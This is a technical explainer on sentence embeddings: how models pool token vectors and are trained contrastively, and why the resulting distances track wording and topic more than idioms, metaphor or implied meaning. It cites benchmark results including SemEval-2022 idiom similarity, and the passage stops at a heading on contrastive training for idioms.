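# Why sentence embeddings miss metaphor, cultural reference and context-dependent meaning, and what tests have shown

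## How a sentence becomes a vector, and the kinds of meaning at issue

A sentence embedding is a vector, or fixed-length list of numbers, that represents a whole sentence or short text. An embedding model computes the vectors, and software treats two texts as more alike the closer their vectors are. Search engines, programs that sort documents by subject, and chatbots that look up passages before answering all use these vectors. The method works well when texts with similar meanings also share similar wording or a topic. It is less reliable when a speaker means something that the words do not state, as with an idiom or a sarcastic remark.

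Sentence vectors make comparison fast. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) calculated that BERT, a language model from 2018, would need 49,995,000 runs to find the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences if it had to process every pair together. That would take about 65 hours on one graphics processor. Computing one vector per sentence took about 5 seconds, and comparing the vectors took another hundredth of a second. But the model processes each sentence alone, so the vector must already contain whatever a later comparison needs.

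### From text to one vector

*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small open model from Google turns a sentence into a vector. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Her joke broke the ice." becomes, roughly, "her", "joke", "broke", "the", "ice" and the full stop. A lookup table then gives each token a starting vector of 512 numbers. At this point, "ice" has the same numbers as it would in a sentence about a frozen pond.

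The vectors then pass through 24 layers of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's vector with a weighted mix of information from the other tokens. Attention in this model is bidirectional, so each token draws on the words both before and after it. The final layer outputs one vector per token. The vector for "ice" now carries some influence from "joke", and it differs from the vector for "ice" in "The ship broke the ice."

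The model then combines the six token vectors into one, a step called pooling. EmbeddingGemma 2 averages them, so each token, including the full stop, contributes a sixth (leaving aside the markers that models add at the start and end of a text). A final layer turns the 512 averaged numbers into 768 and rescales them to give the vector a length of 1. In their survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write the common pooling methods as one weighted sum, $x = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$, where $x_i$ is the vector of token $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. Averaging over $n$ tokens sets every weight to $1/n$. Some other models put all the weight on the first token, and others put it on the last.

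Pooling can be limited to part of a sentence. In *IdioLink*, a test of whether search can find the meaning of an idiom, Golan Hashiloni, Fadlon and colleagues (2026) also built phrase vectors by averaging the token vectors of a single phrase after the model had processed the full sentence. The phrase vector for "broke the ice" is the average of three token vectors, and the joke affects it only through attention.

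To compare two texts, software usually takes the cosine similarity of their vectors $u$ and $v$, which is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} = \frac{\sum_k u_k v_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}}$$

The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2), the products add up to 8 and both lengths are 3, so the similarity is 8/9, about 0.89. For (1, 2, 2) and (2, −2, 1), the similarity is 0. The sum weights every position equally, so a difference confined to a few small numbers out of 768 barely changes the score.

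Raw similarity scores from different models are not directly comparable. In some models the vectors lie within a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts score high. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (He, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rescaling the scores, using the similarity of random items as the baseline. Without such a correction, a cosine of 0.8 means little unless one knows how unrelated sentences score in the same model.

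### How training sets the distances

Averaging a language model's token vectors gives poor sentence embeddings without further training. Reimers and Gurevych measured how closely the ranking of sentence pairs by cosine similarity matched human ratings, where 100 is perfect agreement. Averaged BERT vectors scored 54.81 over seven datasets, below the 61.32 for averaged GloVe vectors, which are older and much simpler. After training on labelled sentence pairs, the base-size BERT model scored 74.89.

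The usual form of this training is now contrastive. It takes pairs of texts that belong together, pulls their vectors towards each other and pushes them away from the vectors of other texts. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, give the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, in a simple form. For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $h_i$ be the vector of one text and $h_i^+$ the vector of its partner. The loss for pair $i$ is

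$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\,h_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\,h_j^+)/\tau}}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, and $\tau$, the "temperature", is a small positive number that magnifies differences between scores. The fraction is the true partner's share of the total over all $N$ candidates in the batch. With only two candidates and a $\tau$ of 0.1, if the partner and the other candidate both score 0.8, the share is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the other candidate's score drops to 0.6, the share rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Training changes the model's parameters to reduce the loss.

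A model easily learns to separate a sentence from random texts, since most are about something else. Developers therefore add "hard negatives", texts that resemble the correct match but are wrong. Gao and colleagues used sentences that contradict the first sentence in each pair, which raised their model's score on a standard similarity test from 84.9 to 86.2.

The kind of similarity the distances measure depends on which texts are paired in training. Many pairs match a search query with a passage that answers it. Others already exist on the web, and Zhang and colleagues list titles paired with the body of the page, posts with comments, and questions with forum answers. Entailment pairs, in which one sentence must be true if the other is, come from datasets that people wrote for research on inference. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such data teach little about implied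 meaning, citing the pair "A boy is jumping on a skateboard" and "The boy does a skateboarding trick." Other pairs are paraphrases, including duplicate questions from Quora and sentences machine-translated into another language and back.

Newer models add machine-made data. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from Alibaba trained on about 150 million pairs written by a language model. EmbeddingGemma 2 instead spends most of its training learning to reproduce the vectors of a larger Google model, and switches to the contrastive loss only in the last stage.

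### Static, encoder and LLM-based models

Static word vectors such as GloVe give each word a single vector for all its uses, and a sentence embedding is the average of these vectors. He and colleagues point out that "gold mine" therefore has the same representation whether it refers to a hole in the ground or a very profitable business. Encoder models such as BERT compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word, attending to the text on both sides of it. Common ones have around 110 million parameters. LLM-based embedding models start from a large language model built to generate text. In these models a token normally can't attend to later tokens, so only the last token can draw on the whole input. The Qwen3 models, which have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, take their embedding from a marker at the end of the text. They also accept a written instruction before a query, so the same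 query can have different vectors for different tasks. EmbeddingGemma 2 falls between the encoder and LLM-based types. Its text part has only 271 million parameters and averages its token vectors, as many encoders do, but Google built it from Gemma 4, a text generator, by making attention bidirectional.

### What people do with the vectors, and how they score them

In retrieval, a system embeds all its documents in advance, embeds each query as it arrives, and ranks the documents by their similarity to the query. In clustering, an algorithm groups texts whose vectors lie close together, without a query or labels, and a person then looks at what the texts in each group have in common.

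Few-shot classification uses a handful of labelled examples per category, such as eight complaints and eight compliments. One method assigns a new text to the category with the nearest average vector. Another trains a small classifier on the vectors, as Reimers and Gurevych did, with larger training sets, to test their sentence embeddings. A classifier can weight each position in the vector separately, so it can rely on a few positions that have little effect on cosine similarity. Researchers also use such classifiers as probes, to test whether the vectors contain a particular piece of information at all.

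Three measures recur in the tests:

- Spearman correlation compares two rankings, usually sentence pairs in order of cosine similarity and the same pairs in order of human ratings; it is 1 when the orders agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated, and papers often multiply it by 100.
- R-Precision, for a query with $K$ relevant documents, is the share of them that appear in the top $K$ results, so that, in an example from Golan Hashiloni and colleagues, five relevant documents at ranks 1, 2, 4, 7 and 8 give 3/5, or 0.6.
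- nDCG@10 gives each relevant document in the first ten results a credit that shrinks with its rank $r$, namely $1/\log_2(r+1)$, and divides the total by the best total possible; with three relevant documents, ranks 1, 2 and 3 score 1, while ranks 3, 7 and 9 score about 0.53.

### Kinds of meaning

Surface meaning is what a reader can take from the words and topic of a text. Intended meaning is what the speaker conveys, and it can differ from surface meaning in several ways.

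An idiom is an expression whose meaning does not follow from the meanings of its words. He et al. give the example of "eager beaver", which means a keen and hard-working person but read word by word would mean an impatient rodent. Idiomaticity comes in degrees. "Salt and pepper" is literal, and to understand "olive oil" the reader has to infer only that the oil comes from olives. Many idioms can also be used literally, as when someone breaks the ice on a frozen lake, so the phrase alone does not show which meaning is intended.

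A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another. In a conventional metaphor, such as "prices climbed", the figurative sense is so common that dictionaries list it. Readers have to work out a novel metaphor for themselves. In "his inbox was a tide that never went out", they must decide which features of a tide apply to the inbox.

A cultural reference depends on knowledge that speaker and audience share. Someone who calls a bankrupt founder "another Icarus" means that ambition caused the bankruptcy, but only people who know the myth will understand this.

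Implicature is meaning one thing by saying another. Sun and colleagues give the example "Bart managed to pass the test", which suggests that nobody expected Bart to pass but does not entail it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry includes metaphor and irony among familiar examples of implicature, so the kinds of meaning discussed here overlap.

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "Sam quit smoking" presupposes that Sam used to smoke, and so do "Sam didn't quit smoking" and "Did Sam quit smoking?" Particular words and constructions trigger presuppositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) entry includes among these triggers definite phrases and factive verbs, such as "regret", which presuppose that what follows is true.

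Stance is the speaker's attitude to the subject or the audience, and how strongly the speaker is committed to it. "The so-called expert spoke for an hour" describes the same event as "The expert spoke for an hour" but also expresses contempt. Sun and colleagues arrange implied meaning on three levels: the single utterance, the speaker and society.

### Two senses of "contextual"

In work on language models, a contextual vector is a token vector that depends on the other tokens in the same input. Every model with attention uses this input context. When linguists call a meaning contextual, they often mean that it depends on outside context, such as who is speaking and to whom, what has just happened, and what both sides already know, none of which need appear in the text.

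"I have an early train tomorrow" is a refusal when it answers "Will you stay for another drink?" If the model gets only the reply, attention among its words cannot bring out the refusal, because the question is missing. If the input includes both lines, the model could in principle represent the refusal. Outside context can thus become part of the input, but someone has to write it down. "Managed" in the sentence about Bart is different, because the word itself carries the hint.

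Shared culture is a middle case. The story of Icarus is not in the remark about the founder, but it is in many of the texts that language models train on, so a model may supply it from its parameters. A model cannot supply the background to a private joke between two colleagues this way, because that background is not in the training texts.

An embedding can miss the intended meaning in three ways. The meaning may be absent from the input, as with the refusal when the question is missing. It may be recoverable from the input but absent from the vector, because the layers never computed it or pooling removed it. Or the vector may contain it with too little weight to affect distances. A low cosine score does not distinguish between these cases. Adding the missing context to the input tests for the first. If a probe, a classifier trained on the vectors, succeeds where cosine similarity fails,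 that suggests the third, provided that the classifier is not just relying on telltale words.

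## Why distances between vectors follow wording and topic

Wording affects the distances between vectors even when every sentence is literal. Researchers have measured this effect and suggested several causes, some much better supported by evidence than others.

### How strong the pull is

*SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,757 sets of three image captions. Two captions in each set mean the same thing in different words, and the third reuses most of the words of one of them but means something different. In one set, the two matching captions describe a child holding a spoon and looking at a cupcake. In the third, the child holds the cupcake and looks at the spoon. A model passes if it rates the two matching captions as more similar to each other than either is to the third. Random scores would pass a third of the time.

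The vectors from the nine embedding models tested recorded which things a sentence mentions far better than how it connects them. When the wrong caption named a different object, all nine models passed more than 90% of the time. When it swapped two objects instead, the best model passed 47% of the time and the worst less than 16%, about half the rate expected from guessing. People passed 97% of the time on the swapped captions.

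Rizwan, Haider and colleagues ran the test on newer and larger embedding models, including Qwen3-Embedding-8B, in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026). These models separated sentences about different people or places almost perfectly. They still did badly when sentences differed only in an attribute, such as a colour, or in a relation, such as "inside" versus "outside".

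Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, ran a stricter test using pairs of sentences that share almost all their words. Some pairs are paraphrases, and others differ in the way that "flights from Oslo to Rome" differs from "flights from Rome to Oslo". Deng balanced the two groups for word overlap, so overlap could not help tell them apart. The results are given as AUC, the chance that a random paraphrase pair scores higher than a random pair of the other kind, so 0.5 is guessing. Most of the 19 embedding models reached 0.55 to 0.65, and the best reached 0.70. Deng also gave both sentences at once to Llama, Mistral and Qwen language models and trained a probe on their internal vectors, which reached 0.90 to 0.96. The text therefore contains the difference, but models lose or bury it when they encode each sentence alone.

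Search systems also favor matching wording. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built 250 queries about people, places and works that go by more than one name. Retrievers scored a document higher when it used the same form of the name as the query, such as "US" in both rather than "US" in one and "United States" in the other. The test statistics for two widely used retrievers were 14.4 and 16.6, where anything above 1.97 is significant. These statistics measure how consistent the preference is, but not how far it moves a document in the ranking.

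In a harsher test, the same researchers paired a document containing the answer with a decoy that lacked it. The decoy was short and repeated the name from the query. The other document had the answer in the middle, with four unrelated sentences on each side. Each of the eight retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in at most 8% of cases. But the test also varied length, repetition and position, so wording alone doesn't account for the result.

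Embedding models do more than match words. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) replaced key words in a small set of documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". The score of BM25, a standard word-matching baseline, fell by more than 89%, while that of a Qwen3 embedding model fell by 38.9%. *PTEB* (2025) used a language model to paraphrase the test inputs of ordinary benchmarks, and average scores dropped on 18 of 20 datasets. In *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, Frank and Afli (2026) tested 16 models on 32 datasets and found that robustness to rewording is only partly related to robustness to changes in length or language.

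### Averaging dilutes a short phrase

The sentence "I initially feared that taking it would make me a guinea pig" comes from a test of idiom similarity described in the section on idioms. It has 12 words, none repeated. If every word had its own vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others, and a sentence's embedding were the average of its word vectors, the cosine of two sentences without repeated words would be the number of words they share, divided by the square root of the product of their lengths in words.

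Replacing "guinea pig" with "test subject" preserves the meaning and 10 of the 12 words. Replacing it with "pig" ruins the meaning but leaves 11 words, all of them shared with the original:

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{12}\,\sqrt{12}} = \frac{10}{12} \approx 0.83 \qquad\qquad \frac{11}{\sqrt{12}\,\sqrt{11}} = \frac{11}{\sqrt{132}} \approx 0.96$$

The wrong sentence is closer. The ten other words account for most of both scores, and their share would be larger in a longer text. With 100 other words, the scores would be 0.98 and 0.995.

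For the right paraphrase to score higher than the wrong one, the attention layers must change the token vectors before they are averaged. They have to turn the vectors of "guinea" and "pig" towards those of "test" and "subject", and so away from the vector that "pig" has in the wrong paraphrase. If all the other vectors stay fixed, both paraphrases score 0.94 when the "guinea" and "pig" vectors have each turned about 39 of the 90 degrees. The full 90-degree turn gives 1 for the right paraphrase and 0.87 for the wrong one. Attention can also spread the idiom's meaning to the vectors of "feared" and "taking", so that more than two of the twelve vectors contribute it to the average.

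Language model layers seem to separate a word's meaning from its form only partly. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compares how much the active neurons overlap when one word is used in different senses and when synonyms are used. In one experiment, a shared word form produced more overlap than a shared meaning at every layer of all three models. Across nine models, the influence of word form declined with depth but never reached zero. These measurements were taken inside language models, not on sentence embeddings, but pooling builds sentence embeddings from the outputs of such layers.

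Fayyaz and colleagues found some direct evidence of dilution. They compared a sentence that answers a query with the same sentence followed by the rest of its article. Retrievers scored the single sentence higher, which the researchers attribute to unrelated content "polluting" the pooled vector. They suspect the same problem in models that take their embedding from the first token, so averaging may not be the only pooling method that causes it.

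Other results suggest that averaging does limited damage. Rizwan and colleagues found that, in language models without embedding training, averaged vectors usually separated paraphrases from look-alikes better than the last token's vector did. Deng also tried matching each token with its closest counterpart in the other sentence, without pooling. This scored 0.62 to 0.71, compared with 0.57 to 0.64 for averaged vectors. Rizwan and colleagues also tested BERTScore, which grades summaries by matching token vectors. In 64% of cases, it gave a text that reused the document's wording without summarising it a score at least as high as the real summary's. If averaging were the main problem, these token-level comparisons should have done much better. Word form already strongly influences the token vectors before they are averaged.

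### Training pairs reward shared wording and topic

Sun and colleagues trace the problem to the training datasets. MS MARCO and Natural Questions, two large collections of search queries with matching passages, supply much of the training data for retrieval. A passage that answers a query usually shares its topic and many of its words, so a model can learn most of these matches from wording alone. Datasets of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings mainly reward close paraphrase. Unsupervised SimCSE encodes each sentence twice, with random parts of the network switched off each time, and treats the two results as a pair, so the wording within each pair is identical.

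The contrastive loss adds to the effect because it nearly vanishes once the right partner is easy to pick out. Suppose the temperature is 0.05, the partner scores 0.8, and 100 other texts in the batch score 0.3 each. The partner's share is then 0.995 and the loss is 0.005. If topic is enough to produce those scores, training does almost nothing to make the model encode finer distinctions. A text on the same topic with a different intended meaning would keep the loss high, but Sun and colleagues argue that the usual datasets contain few such examples. Rizwan and colleagues similarly interpret their own results as a sign that contrastive training tends to teach models the easiest signal, which is often a difference in the things named.

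Results from rerankers give this argument some support. A reranker processes a query and a passage together and outputs a score, so it doesn't have to compress either text into a single vector. On Deng's sentence pairs, one reranker from the BGE family scored 0.94. Rerankers trained on MS MARCO scored only 0.55 to 0.56, no better than ordinary embeddings, even though they also process both sentences together. Deng attributes their low scores to the fact that they measure a passage's relevance rather than sameness of meaning. The models also differ in size, so training may not be the only reason.

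Deng trained three small embedding models on up to 49,000 sentence pairs that share their words but not always their meaning. The models then scored between 0.87 and 0.93 on new pairs of the same kind. They still gave each sentence only one vector, so a single vector can reflect this difference in meaning when the model is trained on such pairs.

Rizwan and colleagues found the same bias in plain language models and in versions trained to follow instructions, neither of which had been through contrastive training. They argue that names and other surface cues help a model predict the next word, so pretraining already builds representations around them. Contrastive training improved the results but didn't remove the bias. The pairs usually used in contrastive training are therefore a well-supported reason why the bias persists, but a weaker explanation of where it comes from.

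### A distinction can be present but carry little weight

A simple example represents four texts as points in a plane. The first coordinate is 10 if the text is about medicine and −10 if it is about farming. The second is 1 if the text uses a phrase literally and −1 if it uses the phrase figuratively. The points are (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1).

K-means clustering is designed to minimise the total squared distance between points and the centre of their group. Grouping the four texts by topic puts each one 1 unit from its group's centre, for a total of 4. Grouping them by literal and figurative use puts each one 10 units away, for a total of 400. The method therefore splits the texts by topic. Cosine similarity also follows topic. Two medical texts score 0.98 although one is literal and the other figurative, while two figurative texts on different topics score −0.98.

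Yet the vectors still contain the distinction between literal and figurative use. The sign of the second coordinate separates the two without error, and a probe trained on a few examples could find it. Multiplying that coordinate by 20 would make the sentences group by literal or figurative use instead of by topic, since the totals would become 1,600 for grouping by topic and 400 for grouping by use.

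Real embeddings fit this picture for some distinctions but not others. Deng tested whether low weight explains the poor scores on paraphrases. For the language models, Deng used a probe on the position-by-position products and differences of the two sentence vectors. This probe can raise the weight of any position that matters, but it scored only 0.51 to 0.64. For one embedding model, BGE-small, a linear probe on the vectors raised the score only from 0.588 to 0.607. Low weight therefore can't be the main problem in these cases. A small neural network trained on 49,000 pairs of sentence vectors from language models reached 0.72 to 0.75, so some information does survive, but in a form that simple reweighting doesn't recover.

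Deng also relies heavily on a linear probe that takes the two vectors joined end to end and performs close to chance. This result proves much less than Deng suggests, because such a probe only adds a score for the first sentence to a score for the second. It cannot detect whether the two sentences match, however much information their vectors contain.

Deng's test also concerns a relation between two sentences. Whether a phrase is literal or figurative is a property of one text, so a probe on single vectors can test for it directly. The paraphrase results don't settle whether those vectors encode it.

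### Crowded vectors and dominant dimensions

In some models, a few dimensions with very large values leave the other dimensions with little weight in the cosine. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but giving both a third coordinate of 10 raises it to 0.99. The same change raises the cosine of the opposite vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) from −1 to 0.98. The scores are now all high and close together, but their order is the same. The order changes when the large coordinate varies from text to text for reasons unrelated to meaning.

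Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a few dimensions dominate the cosine similarity between token vectors in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. Cosine similarity is a sum over dimensions, so they could calculate how much each dimension contributes. In one layer of XLNet, random tokens had an average cosine of 0.98, and a single dimension out of 768 contributed more than 99% of it. In one layer of BERT, removing one dimension almost completely changed which tokens counted as similar. The similarities calculated without that dimension explained less than 5% of the variation in the original ones.

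These dominant dimensions tracked things like punctuation and a token's position in the text, and they influenced the models' predictions less than they influenced cosine similarity. When Timkey and van Schijndel rescaled every dimension to have the same average and spread, cosine similarity moved closer to human judgements of word similarity. The vectors in these models had contained useful information that cosine similarity gave too little weight. The correction by He and colleagues, which uses the similarity of random items as a baseline, adjusts for high scores overall but doesn't directly address dominant dimensions.

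Vectors in transformers commonly crowd together, a property called *anisotropy*. If they were spread evenly over 768 dimensions, most pairs would have cosines within a few hundredths of 0. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) finds average cosines well above that in typical models.

For most models that people use as embedders, though, crowding is a minor problem. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared cosine similarity with 18 other measures on 19 models and seven datasets. Nine models were crowded, meaning that one dimension held more than 1% of the total variance. The best alternative to cosine improved the Spearman correlation with the correct labels by 0.055 on average for these models, but by only 0.001 for the ten well-spread models. On the crowded models, removing the dominant directions restored most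 of what cosine had lost, although this also removes whatever else those directions contain. Most of the models with embedding training were well spread, but E5-Mistral was crowded.

Where crowding only adds a constant to every score, it can't explain Deng's results either, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, points to analyses in which word frequency, capital letters, punctuation and the way a tokenizer splits words also distort similarity.

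### One score for every purpose

"The new tax is a disgrace" and "The new tax is superb" have the same topic but opposite stances. Their vectors should be close together for someone collecting everything written about the tax, but far apart for someone sorting supporters from opponents. If each text has one vector and cosine is the only measure, both people get the same similarity score.

A compromise score creates further problems because the angles between vectors constrain one another. A third text, "What a superb opera", shares only its approving tone with the second. If a general-purpose model gives the two tax remarks 0.9 for their common topic and the two approving remarks 0.9 for their common attitude, each score corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. The angle between "The new tax is a disgrace" and "What a superb opera" can then be at most 52 degrees, so their cosine must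 be at least 0.62, even though they share neither topic nor stance. A related proof, that a text has the same vector in every situation, applies to remarks whose meaning depends on the situation.

*Sentence Smith* (2025) makes controlled edits to sentences and tests whether embedding models wrongly rate the altered version as a good match. Antonyms and negation were among the edits that caused the most errors. Replacing a word with a more general one, which changes the meaning less, accounted for only about 9% of the errors. Many of the models were still moderately robust to reversals, so opposite meanings do have some effect on the distances between vectors.

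In Deng's training experiment, the three embedding models that learned to separate paraphrases from look-alikes got worse at judging general similarity. Their Spearman correlation with human ratings on STS-B, a standard set of sentence pairs, fell from 0.87–0.90 to about 0.61. Their AUC for recognising duplicate Quora questions fell from 0.81–0.83 to 0.69–0.74.

The loss on STS-B seems to come from a conflict between purposes, since that test gives partial credit for related content. The loss on Quora questions is harder to explain this way, because duplicate questions are supposed to have the same meaning. Training on one narrow dataset can also make a model lose some of what it learned earlier, which may account for part of both losses. The logical point about a single score is certain, but it is unclear how much of the observed failure it explains.

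An instruction can loosen this constraint for a query, but usually not for the documents, because a search system embeds them before users submit queries.

### How many dimensions a single vector needs

There is also a mathematical limit on how many different sets of results a search with single vectors can return. Weller and colleagues consider $n$ documents, each with a vector of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. They suppose that for every possible set of $k$ documents there is some query that ranks exactly those $k$ first. They also require a gap of at least $2\gamma$ between the lowest score inside the set and the highest score outside it. In that case

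$$d \;\ge\; \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of possible sets. The proof is short. If two queries return different sets, the required gap forces their vectors to be at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around all the query vectors therefore don't overlap, yet they all fit inside one ball of radius $1 + \gamma$. Comparing volumes shows that there is room for at most $(1 + 1/\gamma)^d$ of them.

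With a gap of 0.2 and a million documents, returning every possible pair takes at least 12 dimensions. Returning every possible set of 100 takes at least 425, and every set of 1,000 at least 3,296. The largest embeddings in research have around 4,096 dimensions, and web search often uses fewer than 1,000. The real requirement is higher than these lower bounds. Weller and colleagues adjusted vectors directly, without text or a language model, until every pair of documents was retrievable. With 100 documents, this took more than 18 dimensions, whereas the formula gives 4. A later paper, *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026), constructs patterns of relevance for which the number of dimensions a single vector needs grows exponentially with the pattern's size.

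To test embedding models on real text, Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short descriptions of invented people and the things they like. Each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing and has two correct answers. Embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct descriptions into their top 100 results, while BM25 was close to perfect. Further training on similar examples barely helped the one embedding model they tried it on.

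The limit on dimensions doesn't explain all of this. In a version with only 46 descriptions, 12 dimensions are enough in principle. The embedding models had far more, but the best of them placed fewer than 60% of the correct descriptions in the top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that received all the descriptions and queries at once, answered every query correctly. Weller and colleagues conclude that the embedding models have other weaknesses too.

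The theorem applies to all retrieval with single vectors, including entirely literal questions about who likes what, so it gives no reason to expect figurative language to be harder than anything else. Marking a phrase as literal or figurative takes only one coordinate, as in the example with four points, and embedding models have hundreds.

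## Idioms: phrases whose meaning is not built from their words

Researchers usually measure how idiomatic a phrase is by asking people to rate it from 0 (fully idiomatic) to 5 (fully literal). He et al. class "research project" as literal, "grandfather clock" as partly idiomatic and "gravy train", an easy way to make money, as idiomatic. Sometimes only one word departs from its usual meaning, like "bee" in "spelling bee", an example from *Geometry of Compositionality* (2016). The meaning of other phrases depends on the sentence. For example, "big fish" can mean an important person or a large fish.

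A model that builds the vector of "big fish" from the vectors of "big" and "fish" will place it near "large fish", which is right when the phrase describes an angler's catch but wrong when it describes a company director. A model with attention can in principle adjust the vectors to the sentence, but it has few examples from which to learn how. Phelps (2022), in *drsphelps at SemEval-2022 Task 2*, calculated that a set of test idioms made up, on average, only 4.9% of the uses of their component words, so a model learns those words almost entirely from their other uses.

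### The SemEval test of idiom similarity

SemEval is a series of competitions in which research teams run their systems on the same language test. One part of *SemEval-2022 Task 2* (Tayyar Madabushi, Gow-Smith and colleagues, 2022) tests whether sentence similarity scores reflect the meaning of idioms. The organisers collected sentences in English, Portuguese and Galician that contain phrases such as "guinea pig". Language experts wrote a short paraphrase for each meaning of each phrase, and annotators chose the one that fitted each sentence.

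Each test item has three versions of a sentence. $E$ is the original, $E_c$ replaces the phrase with the correct paraphrase, and $E_i$ replaces it with an incorrect one. For the guinea pig sentence in the earlier calculation, the replacements are "test subject" and "pig". The similarity scores should meet two conditions:

$$\mathrm{sim}(E, E_c) = 1 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{sim}(E, E_i) = \mathrm{sim}(E_c, E_i)$$

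The condition on the right holds because two sentences with the same meaning must be equally similar to any third sentence. Plain word averaging, as in that calculation, fails both conditions. It gives 0.83 where the score should be 1, and 0.96 and 0.87 where the two scores should be equal.

The test also includes literal uses, so a system can't pass by always choosing the figurative meaning. When snow falls "in a thick, wet blanket", the correct paraphrase is "damp blanket" and the incorrect one is "killjoy". A system that rated every pair as identical would satisfy both equations, but it would fail on the test's ordinary sentence pairs, which have human similarity ratings.

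The measure is Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores, so a system can do well without meeting either equation exactly. For pairs with an incorrect paraphrase, the target is the system's own score for $\mathrm{sim}(E_c, E_i)$.

Teams could enter with or without training on similarity data for idioms. The table shows the organisers' baselines, the best idiom score in each setting, and Phelps's system, which used BERTRAM, a method explained below.

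| System | Trained on idiom similarity data | Idioms | Ordinary sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| BERTRAM | No | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Team "colorful" | No | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Baseline | Yes | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| BERTRAM | Yes | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Team YNU-HPCC | Yes | 0.43 | 0.66 |

Without idiom training, the baseline scored 0.23 on idioms and 0.83 on ordinary sentences, so a good general similarity score is little guide to how well a model handles idioms. Training on idioms raised the baseline's idiom score to 0.40 but lowered its score on ordinary sentences to 0.60. The organisers trained that version without the usual ordinary sentence pairs, which accounts for at least part of the drop. The best idiom score was 0.43 with or without idiom training, about half of what the same kinds of system score on ordinary sentences.

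### Giving each idiom its own token

The baseline's score of 0.23 already reflects one attempted fix. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues added each phrase to the model's vocabulary as a single token, so "guinea pig" is one token. This follows a hypothesis in linguistics that people process an idiom as one unit. Each new token starts as a random vector, and the organisers did no further pretraining to give it a meaning.

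A random vector contains no information about test subjects, yet earlier work by the same group found that it improves the representation of sentences with idioms. The reason is that it removes misleading information. In the simplified calculation, where every word has its own vector at right angles to the rest, the original sentence now has 11 tokens and shares 10 of them with each paraphrase:

$$\mathrm{sim}(E,E_c) = \frac{10}{\sqrt{11}\,\sqrt{12}} \approx 0.87 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{sim}(E,E_i) = \frac{10}{\sqrt{11}\,\sqrt{11}} \approx 0.91$$

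The correct paraphrase has moved closer, from 0.83 to 0.87, and the incorrect one has moved away, from 0.96 to 0.91. The incorrect paraphrase still leads only because it is one word shorter. But the new token also hides the words when they are informative. In a sentence about an angler, replacing "big fish" with a random token removes the reference to a fish.

BERTRAM replaces the random numbers with a learned vector. It was designed for rare words, which models also represent badly because the words seldom appear in training data. BERTRAM is trained on common words whose vectors are already known, and it learns to reproduce each vector from the word's spelling and some sentences that contain the word. It can then produce a vector for an expression that has none. It first computes a vector from the letter sequences in the expression and feeds this into BERT together with an example sentence.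 BERT outputs a vector for the expression in that context. An attention layer then combines the vectors from all the example sentences into one, which goes into the main model's lookup table.

Phelps took example sentences for each idiom from a large collection of web text. Scores on the development data rose quickly up to about 15 examples per idiom and then levelled off, although the best result came with 150. On the test data, the idiom score was 0.40, compared with 0.23 for random tokens, and the score on ordinary sentences didn't fall. Phelps also replaced the baseline's multilingual BERT with a separate model for each language, which may account for some of the gain. The system scored much lower in Galician (0.29) than in English (0.44) or Portuguese (0.48). There was less Galician text to draw examples from, and no Galician similarity data to train on.

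The quality of the examples mattered too. When Phelps used ten random examples of "fish story", the correlation on the development data was only 0.19. Those examples mixed tall tales, literal stories about fish and a film called *A Fish Story*. Phelps then removed proper names and misuses by hand and randomly chose ten of the remaining examples for each English idiom. The overall idiom score rose from 0.41 to 0.45, and the score for "panda car", a British term for a police car, rose from 0.40 to 0.85. But "eager beaver" fell from 0.49 to 0.35, so the results for single idioms are noisy.

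Both kinds of token need a list of idioms in advance. They also give a phrase the same starting vector whether its meaning is literal or figurative, so the attention layers have to distinguish the two.

### Contrastive training on idioms

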